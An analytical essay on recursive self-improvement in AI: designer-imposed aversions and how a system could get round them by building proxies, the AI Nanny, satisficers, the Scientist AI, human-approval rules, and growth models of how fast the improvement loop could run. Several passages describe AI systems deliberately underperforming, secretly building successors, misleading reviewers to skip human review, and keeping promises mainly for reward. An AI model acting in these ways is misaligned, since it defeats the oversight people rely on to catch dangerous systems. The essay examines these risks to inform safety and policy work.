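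The earlier worked example shows how this could happen. In it, starting at once was worth 0.60 and improving first was worth 0.85. Suppose the system's designers add an aversion to editing its own code that counts as a loss of 0.40. Editing is then worth 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45, which is less than 0.60, so the system won't do it. But if a proxy would help just as much, and the extra effort of building it counts as a loss of only 0.10, building one is worth 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75. That is more than 0.60, so the system builds the proxy.

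The size of the aversion matters as well as its scope. If everything except the aversion mattered ten times as much, editing would be worth 8.5 − 0.4 = 8.1 and starting at once would be worth 6, so the system would choose to edit despite the aversion. An absolute ban would avoid this problem, but almost anything a machine does has some tiny chance of making it more capable, so a machine that took the ban literally might do nothing.

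Omohundro's argument works well against an aversion to one particular act, but it is weaker against an aversion to the result. Someone who only dislikes the feeling of cheating might pay a friend to cheat for them, but someone who doesn't want to win unfairly would not. Similarly, a machine averse to becoming more capable by any route would have no reason to look for a proxy. Omohundro's paper on the drives allows for restrictions that designers formulate extremely carefully.

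Nobody knows how to specify such an aversion. If it covered every tool that helps the machine think, the machine couldn't even write a to-do list. If it covered only major gains, someone would have to define "major". Developers of language models would probably train the aversion from examples instead of writing it down, and the model might then learn to avoid only the kinds of self-improvement in the examples. Calling the approach "hopeless" seems too strong, but the burden is on the designers to show that they have covered the routes a clever machine could find.

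Goertzel's AI Nanny relies partly on an aversion. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, imagines a system somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a vast number of robots. Its designers would program it with several goals and inhibitions, including:

- a strong inhibition against modifying those goals
- a strong inhibition against *rapidly* modifying its general intelligence
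- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do its job
- a mandate to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Under these restrictions, the Nanny couldn't make itself dramatically more intelligent. Goertzel admits this is a drawback, but he thinks it's worth accepting for a limited period while people work out how to create something better.

The word "rapidly" is vague. Few people would call an improvement of 1 per cent a year rapid, but over 200 years it would multiply the Nanny's abilities by about seven. At 3 per cent a year, it would multiply them by about 370.

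Goertzel also replies to Omohundro, whose arguments he considers mainly evolutionary. He says they apply to an AI that competes for survival with others of about equal power, and the Nanny would have no such competitors. This answers only part of Omohundro's argument, because the chess robot has a reason to improve its search program even if it is the only robot in the world. The Nanny's mandate could also give it a reason to improve itself, since greater intelligence would help it find and stop anyone who might be secretly building a more intelligent system. Its designers would be relying on the inhibition to outweigh that reason for two centuries.

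*Nanny AI* mentions another objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who suggested that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building an AI that is reliably friendly to people. Goertzel finds it wholly implausible that the Nanny would be harder to build than a friendly AI, because the Nanny's goals don't have to survive radical self-modification. He is probably right that this makes the Nanny easier to build. But its designers would still have to give it the right goals, and a mistake in them would be very hard to undo because the Nanny would control the world's robots.

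### Giving it goals that self-improvement would hardly help

Designers could try to avoid giving a machine reasons to improve itself, instead of opposing those reasons. LeCun's short, limited tasks and Drexler's services are examples of this approach. Another idea is to make the machine less ambitious. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer stops looking once it finds something good enough. If its target is nine paperclips, it can stop once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten, since it can then expect nine on average. Such a machine would seem to have little use for more intelligence.

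Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that this is much less safe than it looks. His argument is roughly this:

1. A maximizer always makes the choice with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes settles for less.
2. So a satisficer can expect at least as much utility if it turns itself into a maximizer with the same goal.
3. If the satisficer is able to modify itself, this may be much easier than working out a detailed plan to reach its target.
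4. So unless its designers have managed to rule it out, the satisficer may well become a maximizer.

One of Armstrong's readers supplied an example. Sally is a satisficer who wants to expect at least nine paperclips, and she is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, she gets ten. Sally knows she would accept the nine because nine is enough, so her expected prize is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would turn down the nine and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximizer before the show.

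Other readers pointed out that Sally needn't rewrite herself if she chooses a whole strategy in advance. She could decide to turn down the nine paperclips, and she would then already be acting like a maximizer. A satisficer that already expects to reach its target has no reason to become a maximizer, but it would be indifferent between that and staying as it is. Indifference is not very reassuring in a powerful machine, because something else would then have to settle the choice.

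Much depends on how designers set the limit. A gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips produces ten on average, so a satisficer like Sally would find it acceptable, even though it will almost certainly produce nothing. If designers instead made every paperclip after the ninth worthless to the machine, the gamble would be worth almost nothing to it, and it would make nine. This machine would have no reason to build a successor that took such gambles. But it might still spend enormous resources checking that it had nine, unless its goal also gave it a reason to stop.

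Designers could also make the machine's utility fall if it made too many paperclips, so that it would prefer not to become a paperclip maximizer. This seems an improvement. But even a machine with this limited goal might find that the quickest way to get nine paperclips is to build a more powerful assistant, and the assistant might carry on after the ninth. The limits would have to cover everything the machine leaves behind, including any assistant it builds.

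### Building a machine without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most thorough version of this approach, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it but have no goals of its own.

They break agency down into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning the range of things a system can do. They argue that a system needs all three to be dangerous in the ways that worry them, so removing one should be enough to prevent most forms of loss of control. The Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, but its designers would both remove the goals and restrict what it can do, to be on the safe side.

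The system would have two parts. A world model would generate theories that might explain the data and give more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. An inference machine would then take a question and a possible answer, and estimate the probability that the answer is correct by averaging over the theories. For example, a biologist could ask how likely a certain drug is to shrink a certain tumour and get a probability back.

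Several features are meant to keep goals from creeping in:

- The machine starts afresh with each question and keeps no memory of earlier ones, so it has nowhere to store a long-term plan.
- Its training rewards accurate probabilities for a fixed set of data, not effects on the world.
- Each question has only one correct probability, which leaves the machine no freedom to choose an answer for its consequences.
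- Users can ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, so that the machine doesn't make predictions that come true because people believe them.

Bengio and colleagues also think a theory with a hidden agenda would be less probable than simpler ones. Every extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its initial probability, so ten bits of "agentic instructions" would make it 1,024 times less likely. They say this needs more research, and a real neural network would only approximate the ideal calculation.

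If the design worked, the machine would have no instrumental reason to improve itself, because it would have no goal that greater ability would help it achieve. But accuracy has to be a standard used in training, not something the machine pursues. A machine that tried to maximize its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable or make itself more intelligent.

The more obvious danger is that someone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent. A user could write a simple program that asks it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer, adds the result to the next question, and repeats. If the Scientist AI answered that the agent would upgrade itself, the program would attempt the upgrade. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a second copy of the Scientist AI as a guardrail to block any answer too likely to lead to harm. That might protect a company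 from careless customers, but it wouldn't stop someone who had a copy of the system and could remove the guardrail.

They also hope people will use the Scientist AI to help build superintelligent systems safely. They think it would be more trustworthy for this than an agent, which might sabotage the design to suit its own goals. So even a machine with no goals could take part in recursive self-improvement, as long as people kept asking it how to build a better one.

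### Requiring human approval

The measures discussed so far all change the machine, but a rule against self-improvement without human approval can also apply to the people who run the machine.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains a rule that AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve and help. The rule also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so Omohundro's proxies would break it just as much as edits to the machine's own code. The statement came out of a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from China and the West. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

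The signatories also proposed ways to enforce their red lines. Governments would register large training runs, and developers would have to show that their systems won't cross the lines. Countries that didn't adopt matching rules would lose access to global markets. The statement is not binding, but *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the senior Chinese officials who met the scientists were enthusiastic about it. As a sign of continuing official interest, MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, which wrote that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend", including recursive self-improvement, and that this calls for vigilance.

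The rule is harder to apply to a developer-run loop, in which people have already approved the work in general terms. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. An engineer who writes a short prompt has approved the task and perhaps assisted with it. If the model then makes a hundred decisions about its successor, it isn't clear how many the engineer has approved.

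Companies don't agree on what they would be approving. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) explains that some apply the term whenever AI contributes to improving models, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process. Under the broad definition, the industry has been doing it for years. A ban based on the narrow definition would be easy to evade, since a company could employ someone to press a button so that the process was no longer fully autonomous. A useful rule would have to specify which decisions need approval and give the people making them enough time and information to say no.

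Developers can also train models to respect human decisions about AI. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) says that models should use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version adds a principle of cooperating when people monitor, correct or shut down a model, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar in philosophy and practice to the previous one. Anthropic publishes a comparable document called Claude's constitution.

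A principle like this has an advantage over Omohundro's aversion because nobody has to list the kinds of self-improvement it covers. A model that secretly built a proxy would be evading oversight, whatever technique it used. But the principle works only if training makes the model follow it, and there is reason to doubt that it will, because the late copy of o3 kept its promises mainly when it expected a reward for honesty. The principle also does not stop the developer-run loop. If OpenAI tells a model to help build its successor, faithfulness to human intent gives the model a reason to do it.

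Limits on the companies themselves would have to come from governments or from agreements between companies. Chan and colleagues, who include Hinton and Bengio as well as senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, set out proposals in September 2026. They would like policymakers to consider:

- making companies report how much of their AI research AI does, how they divide their computing power, and how they decide to give internal systems more freedom
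- having independent evaluators test systems before companies use them internally, or placing auditors inside companies, much as American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants
- requiring adequate safety measures before automated research can continue, or limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period
- preparing ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres, and to check that companies and countries are keeping to any agreement
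- confining some automated research systems to isolated networks.

Most of these measures would give governments the information and tools to slow the loop down, without forbidding it in advance. That seems sensible while the evidence on how fast it could run is so uncertain. Chan and colleagues found that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover a company's use of AI in its own research or don't specify what it must report. The laws they cite include California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025. They also warn that governments could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

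### What developers would gain and give up

The main argument for restraint is that it would give people more time. If AI systems build their successors with little human involvement, people may lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice problems. Chan and colleagues worry that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of the next one. A slower process with people at each step would give them a chance to catch this, and to stop if they found something they couldn't fix. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, told the Associated Press that moving toward fully autonomous AI research is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He is concerned partly because AI works much faster than the people it replaces.

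Restraint would also slow progress on everything else AI might do. Chan and colleagues point out that an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures by years or decades. Nobody knows how large the loss would be. Yudkowsky writes that it depends on how much capability a machine can gain by modifying itself, and at what stage. A well-resourced developer could leave out self-modification and still stay ahead if the gain is small, but if it is large, careful developers will fall behind unless everyone else is careful too.

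Suppose a careful developer's best system is eight times as capable, on some scale, as a reckless rival's, and the careful developer doubles its system's capability every year. If the rival uses self-improvement to double its own system's capability twice a year, it gains one doubling a year and catches up in three years. If it doubles six times a year, it catches up in about seven months. Faster self-improvement therefore gives developers more reason to avoid it, but also reduces the time a single developer gains by doing so.

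Companies give competition as a reason not to stop alone. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that Anthropic supports a pause in AI development only if several leading AI companies, in more than one country, stop on the same terms. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had dropped its central commitment never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone". Nolan notes that some observers suspected the company of stirring up interest before its stock market flotation.

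Kaplan's argument has some force, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to continue, and every competitor can make it about the others. A company that stopped would at least not add to the pressure on its rivals. In 2011, Goertzel made the same argument as Kaplan about countries, predicting that China and Russia would treat an American halt as an opportunity rather than an example to follow.

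Every developer capable of breaking an agreement would have to comply with it. If 20 such developers each had an independent 90 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all of them complied would be about 12 per cent. The critic of Yudkowsky's proposal thinks any plan to rely on less efficient AI is doomed for this reason, unless the world becomes convinced that the situation is extraordinarily dire.

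Monitoring could, however, reduce the number of developers able to break an agreement. Training a leading model and running the experiments that lead up to it both take a great many chips. If inspectors could monitor the largest data centres, a defector would have to work with far less computing power than the developers who complied. That might leave the defector too far behind to matter, unless self-improvement needed very little computing power.

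## How fast could the improvement loop run, and what would human approval change?

A rule that slows the improvement loop gains more time if the loop would otherwise run very fast. Economists and AI researchers have modeled its possible speed with growth equations, and the results range from progress that gradually fades to growth without limit in a finite time, depending on the inputs. Compulsory human review of each new system would rule out growth without limit in a finite time, but AI could still improve far faster than it does today.

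### The basic equation

Ord begins with an equation that several recent papers on the intelligence explosion share:

dA/dt = k × A^r

A is AI capability, and dA/dt is how fast it grows. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r determines how strongly a gain in capability speeds up further gains. If r is 1, doubling A doubles dA/dt, so A grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed interest rate.

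The effect of r is easiest to see in how long A takes to double. Each time A doubles, the next doubling requires twice as large a gain, but growth is 2^r times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the results are:

| r | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 8.5, 12, 17 | Growth continues, but more slowly than an exponential |
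| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | Exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | No finite limit after about 20 months |
| 2 | 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | No finite limit after 12 months |

When r is 2, the doublings take 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … months, which adds up to 12. Capability would therefore pass every finite level within a year, and its graph would have a vertical asymptote at 12 months.

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. He thinks growth toward a vertical asymptote could still be a good description of the early part of a process that later levels off, as exponential growth often is. Capability might level off near the limits of intelligence itself, or much earlier, at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. Even if the equation fitted only for a short time, capability could rise enormously in that time.

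### Faster than exponential without an asymptote

In the basic equation, any growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote. Ord shows that this happens because the equation raises A to a power, which is a convenient choice but not the only possible one. If the growth of A is instead proportional to A × log(A), A can rise from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in four years. This growth eventually overtakes every exponential, but A remains finite at every date.

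The doublings in this example take about 12, 7, 5 and 4 months, and so on. They keep getting shorter, but too slowly for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time.

Ord thinks this kind of growth is plausible if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as their number grows, because they can use one another's results. But it needs a fairly exact balance, which duplicated work or a shortage of easy ideas could upset. The equation also has a more serious problem with time. Without that problem, Ord would have treated this kind of growth as a curiosity.

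### Generation time

The basic equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every discovery immediately made the researchers faster. In practice, a company has to build a better system before it can use it. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a speaker, where the volume rises in steps because sound from the speaker has to reach the microphone before it can be amplified again. At a distance of 30 metres, each step lasts about a tenth of a second and people often don't notice it, whereas a step in AI development can last months.

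Ord calls the time for one full turn of the loop the "generation time". If generation time has a minimum, however short, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each generation adds a finite amount, no matter how large, so capability can't become infinite in that period.

He proves that there is an asymptote only if two things are true. Generation times have to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period, and the gains have to add up to more than any limit. Doing extremely well on one can't make up for failing the other. Two of his examples show how strange this can be:

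- The first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. Each one multiplies A by 2^A. There is no asymptote, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.
- The nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to A. This has an asymptote.

If A starts at 1 in the first example, it has more than 600 digits after about two years, even though there is no asymptote. The asymptote in the second example is about a century away, and A grows slowly for most of that time. So we can't infer how fast A will grow in the near term from whether its growth has an asymptote.

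The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simpler example in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, with speed growing without limit as the four-year mark approaches. But factories would still need time to produce each new generation of chips, however quickly the designers think.

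Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times could come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds. But scaffolding is only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model never changes. Designing a better pretraining process takes months, and replacing the current method of making advanced chips could take decades.

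A discussion between three AI researchers, which 张 summarizes in the Chinese news article *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, gives some practical support for this. Charlie O'Neill described a coding model whose developers test an updated version every five hours and release it if it has improved. But after hundreds of small updates, some training methods make a model lose abilities it learned earlier. Beren Millidge added that a model eventually stops benefiting from further training, so developers have to start again with a new one.

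The three nevertheless expect the interval between new models to fall from three months to a week, a day and eventually an hour. A minimum interval of an hour would still rule out an asymptote, but people would find it hard to keep up.

In Ord's own picture, capability first grows exponentially at a pace that human researchers set. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher, machine-driven rate, and finally levels off. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, which would help outsiders tell what phase the companies were in.

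A rising growth rate doesn't by itself show that capability is approaching a vertical asymptote, where it would become infinite in a finite time. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would still be finite at every date.

### Adding a human review

Suppose capability doubles in every generation, and the generations take 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on. Infinitely many fit into 12 months. Now suppose people have to spend a month reviewing each new system before it can start work on the next. The generations then take 7, 4, 2.5, 1.75 months and so on, and the first n of them take

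12 × (1 − 1/2^n) + n months

With the reviews, 12 generations take just under 24 months, so capability rises 2^12 = 4,096-fold in two years. It has risen only fourfold after one year, when it would have become infinite without the reviews.

The review removes the asymptote because no generation can take less than a month. It doesn't stop growth from being enormous, and the length of the review matters a great deal:

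| Review of each generation | Generations completed in 24 months | Rise in capability | Doubling time in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit | Approaches zero |
| One week | 52 | About 4.5 quadrillion-fold | One week |
| One month | 12 | 4,096-fold | One month |
| Three months | 4 | 16-fold | Three months |
| Six months | 2 | 4-fold | Six months |

No real system could improve four quadrillion-fold in two years, so something else would stop the growth long before then. But the table does show that the effect of requiring human approval depends heavily on how long approval takes. A three-month review would hold progress to 16-fold, the same as if AI had never shortened the original six-month generations.

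If Ord is right that generation times have a minimum even without the review, then the review only lowers the final pace, because there would be no asymptote for it to prevent. For example, if training could never take less than a week, capability would eventually double about once a week without reviews and about once every five weeks with them.

People would be increasingly tempted to shorten the reviews. By the twelfth generation, the AI systems would finish their part in about two hours and then wait a month for human review. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a professor who expects that once AI can run whole research projects, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies will do everything they can to remove the humans.

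Companies could also obey the rule but make larger improvements in each generation. If capability quadrupled between reviews instead of doubling, it could rise about 17 million-fold over 12 reviews. A limit on growth itself would prevent this. If capability could no more than double every six months, it could rise at most 16-fold in two years, however companies divided the work.

Such a limit would need an agreed measure of capability, and Ord explains why one is hard to find. Progress in computer chess looks steady on the usual Elo scale, but that scale is logarithmic, so the same progress looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a particular player. Some measures can even become infinite without anything remarkable happening. A system that gets 99 per cent of its tasks right makes about one mistake per 100 tasks, and one that gets 99.9 per cent right makes about one per 1,000.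 For a system that made no mistakes, the average number of tasks between mistakes would be infinite, but the system might still be bad at everything outside the test.

### Returns to research effort

Whether the loop would speed up at all depends on r. Economists usually explain it by two effects that work against AI progress. Researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work, and new ideas get harder to find once people have used up the easy ones. A standard equation for this, from the economist Charles Jones, is

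dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up with more labour, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In the AI version, A is usually the efficiency of AI software.

Suppose AI does all the research. If its software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L grows in proportion to A. Putting this into the equation raises the exponent of A to 1 + λ − β. This exponent is Ord's r, and it is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β.

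Chan and colleagues use r for λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Their r and Ord's are both above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, so the threshold for acceleration is the same, but other values differ. If λ were 0.6 and β were 0.3, for example, Ord's r would be 1.3 and theirs would be 2.

They report estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If returns stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would accelerate once AI had taken over all the research. Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly:

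1. The average estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a difference of 0.39.
2. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes about 76 per cent as long as the last.
3. The first takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the current rate for software.
4. After about 8.5 doublings, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.
5. This takes about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

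The AI workforce behind this progress could do the work of about 20 million researchers, according to Chan and colleagues, who give a range of 2 million to 200 million. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 to do what a researcher does in a day. The calculation assumes that AI with expert ability would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

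The estimates of r are very uncertain. The 90 per cent credible intervals for the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one lies entirely above 1. If r were 0.73 and β were still 1.01, progress would slow even with AI doing all the work, with each doubling taking about 21 per cent longer than the last.

The average value of λ is also suspiciously high. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is odd if they sometimes duplicate one another's work. In Ord's account, λ is never more than 1. Computing power was growing rapidly in the same period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on having more chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make r look higher than it is.

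Other flaws could make r look too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made to models after pretraining. Counting researchers also misses gains in their quality, which matter because even a vast number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting people who publish papers, which could bias the result either way.

Ord's point about generation time also affects the calculation, because by the ninth doubling, efficiency would be doubling every two weeks, while training a leading model can take three months or more. To keep up that pace, companies would have to train much faster, keep improving the same model or get several doublings from each new one. Given these returns, 17 months is a fair estimate if training time doesn't slow progress, but there is little direct evidence on whether it would.

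### Bottlenecks

Computing power is probably the most disputed bottleneck. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and small experiments may be poor guides to what works in the largest models. If experiments have to grow along with those models, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone couldn't produce an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues don't think anyone knows whether experiments have to grow in this way. Researchers can already predict some results from very small tests, and AI might help them predict more.

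The gains from better algorithms may depend on having more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that many past algorithmic advances helped large models much more than small ones. It also describes an extreme case in which better algorithms improve capability only if there is enough computing power to use them. In that case, automated researchers could invent better methods and still have to wait for more chips to benefit from them.

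Training data is a constraint that varies more between fields. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text won't grow fast enough after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. But in mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers. Much AI research is similar, since an agent can try a change and measure the result. Biology may depend on experiments that take much longer and produce less reliable results.

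Tasks that AI can't do well could hold back the rest, as Amdahl's law implies. If AI can improve only one of two stages in training a model, progress slows as the other stage becomes most of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary burst of progress a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI learns to improve the other stage too. They think such spurts are likely, because AI is better at some parts of the work than others. Some parts also have a natural limit. A program that already uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

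More chips could relieve some of these constraints, and better AI brings in money to buy them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production, each with longer delays than the last. Even if software improvements were too weak to start an explosion, the three loops together could do so later. Forethought thinks the combined loops are very likely to accelerate eventually. They would probably take much longer to get going, since people or robots would have to build factories.

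### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues also try to work out whether AI progress could already keep accelerating if the supply of human researchers, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. In their main model, this requires the following product to be greater than 1:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of efficiency on capability)

The return to research is the ratio of growth in efficiency to growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is estimated at 1. The effect of efficiency on capability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, is estimated at about 6.5, so a 10 per cent gain in efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.6 points. The loop would therefore sustain itself if each extra point increased research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

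They compare this threshold with recent experience at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's best model in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on how fast engineers worked. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9 per cent for each of the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have taken a more than ninefold gain, and even the fourfold figure is probably too high.

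The loop may be close to the threshold, but Cotra's later estimate of a tenfold gain doesn't show that it has crossed it. The estimate is for the models Anthropic was using in October 2026, which presumably score higher than Opus 4.8, so the gain has to cover more points. It also concerns the productivity of researchers, and labour is only one part of research effort.

The 9 per cent is also an average over a period when AI was rapidly becoming more useful, so the latest models may do better. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. If the company is using its chips sensibly, it must expect a large benefit from that work.

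Crossing the threshold wouldn't necessarily mean rapid progress in everything, because the loop needs only the skills that improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate, at least in the near term, in fields like programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the results. Progress in messier work might remain slow unless AI research produced, say, a much better way of learning from experience.

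### What researchers expect

Thorstad's scepticism about the growth assumptions behind the singularity hypothesis looks well founded if they include an asymptote, meaning endless growth in a finite time. Ord's work strengthens that criticism, because such growth requires the time between generations to approach zero. But a tenfold increase in the pace of AI progress would not require this, and Ord warns that such an increase could be dangerous.

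The writer Ramez Naam is sceptical about more modest versions too. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues and concludes that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison of 9 per cent with 15 per cent suggests that less than a doubling would be enough, so estimates from the same model can evidently differ a lot depending on the data. Naam also argued that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, but he was writing in September 2026, before METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. He expects AI to improve incredibly fast by the standards of other technologies, and says he could be wrong about the rest.

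Cotra draws nearly the opposite conclusion from METR's report. Cotra argues that if AI has already sped up research this much, better AI should speed it up further, and that the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. But Cotra also points out that faster research uses up the easier ideas faster, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate. AI's contribution therefore has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, and grow even faster to increase it.

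The AI researcher Ege Erdil is less confident that the process will happen soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. His median date for the full automation of work is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated him, puts the chance of such an explosion at more than 50 per cent. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that either figure was high enough to require serious preparation. Erdil's timeline has shortened considerably since an earlier interview with Patel, in which he and Tamay Besiroglu suggested that human-level AI was still about three decades off.

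In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one in three chance of superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year if nobody slows down. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he agrees with sceptics that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at real jobs.

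These are the views of people who have chosen to speak publicly about the subject. Field and colleagues tried to find out what a wider group of researchers thought by interviewing 25 people in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine were academics, with the rest from other companies and non-profits. The results were:

- 20 of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.
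- 16 expressed some scepticism about explosive growth because of technical constraints.
- 11 mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.
- Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement.

People at the leading companies generally saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Academics pointed to decades of failed predictions about AI, and sceptics noted that companies have a reason to impress investors. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the former to be harder to automate.

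These results are weak evidence of what researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom didn't take part, and found some participants through personal contacts or by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement. Such people are probably more likely than their colleagues to take the idea seriously. The interviews also took place a year before most of the evidence about AI's effect on research at Anthropic and OpenAI. They are better evidence that someone can doubt an explosion and still worry about it, since at least 11 of the 25 participants must have done both.

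### Where a machine's motives would matter

None of these equations includes what a machine wants, so two machines that do the same work produce the same growth, even if only one has a built-in drive to improve. Such a drive would therefore change the loop's speed only if it changed the work the machine does.

A machine could slow the loop by deliberately working below its ability. If this halved k in the basic equation, improvement would take twice as long, and an asymptote at 12 months would move to 24. The curve would keep the same shape, so the slowdown would delay an explosion without preventing it.

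The machines' refusal to continue the loop would have a larger effect. Ord's results assume that growth stays above zero at every level of capability. If machines stopped at roughly human level, as Salib predicts, growth would fall to zero, and the loop's potential speed at higher levels wouldn't matter. People could restart the loop by retraining the machines or doing the work themselves.

A cautious machine might also keep improving but check that each successor had the same goals. If each check took a month, it would have the same effect as a month of human review, and capability in the earlier example would rise 4,096-fold in two years. But a machine that became faster could probably check faster too. People can't speed up their reviews this way unless they hand much of the reviewing to AI.

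A machine's motives would affect the speed most if people were the slowest part of the loop. A machine that only carried out its assigned tasks would wait for each review to finish, but one with a strong reason to improve itself might try to mislead the reviewers or build its successor in secret. In the example, avoiding the reviews would cut the time for 12 generations from 24 months to less than 12. A company that wanted to overtake its rivals would have a similar reason to cut the reviews short, even if its machines would wait.
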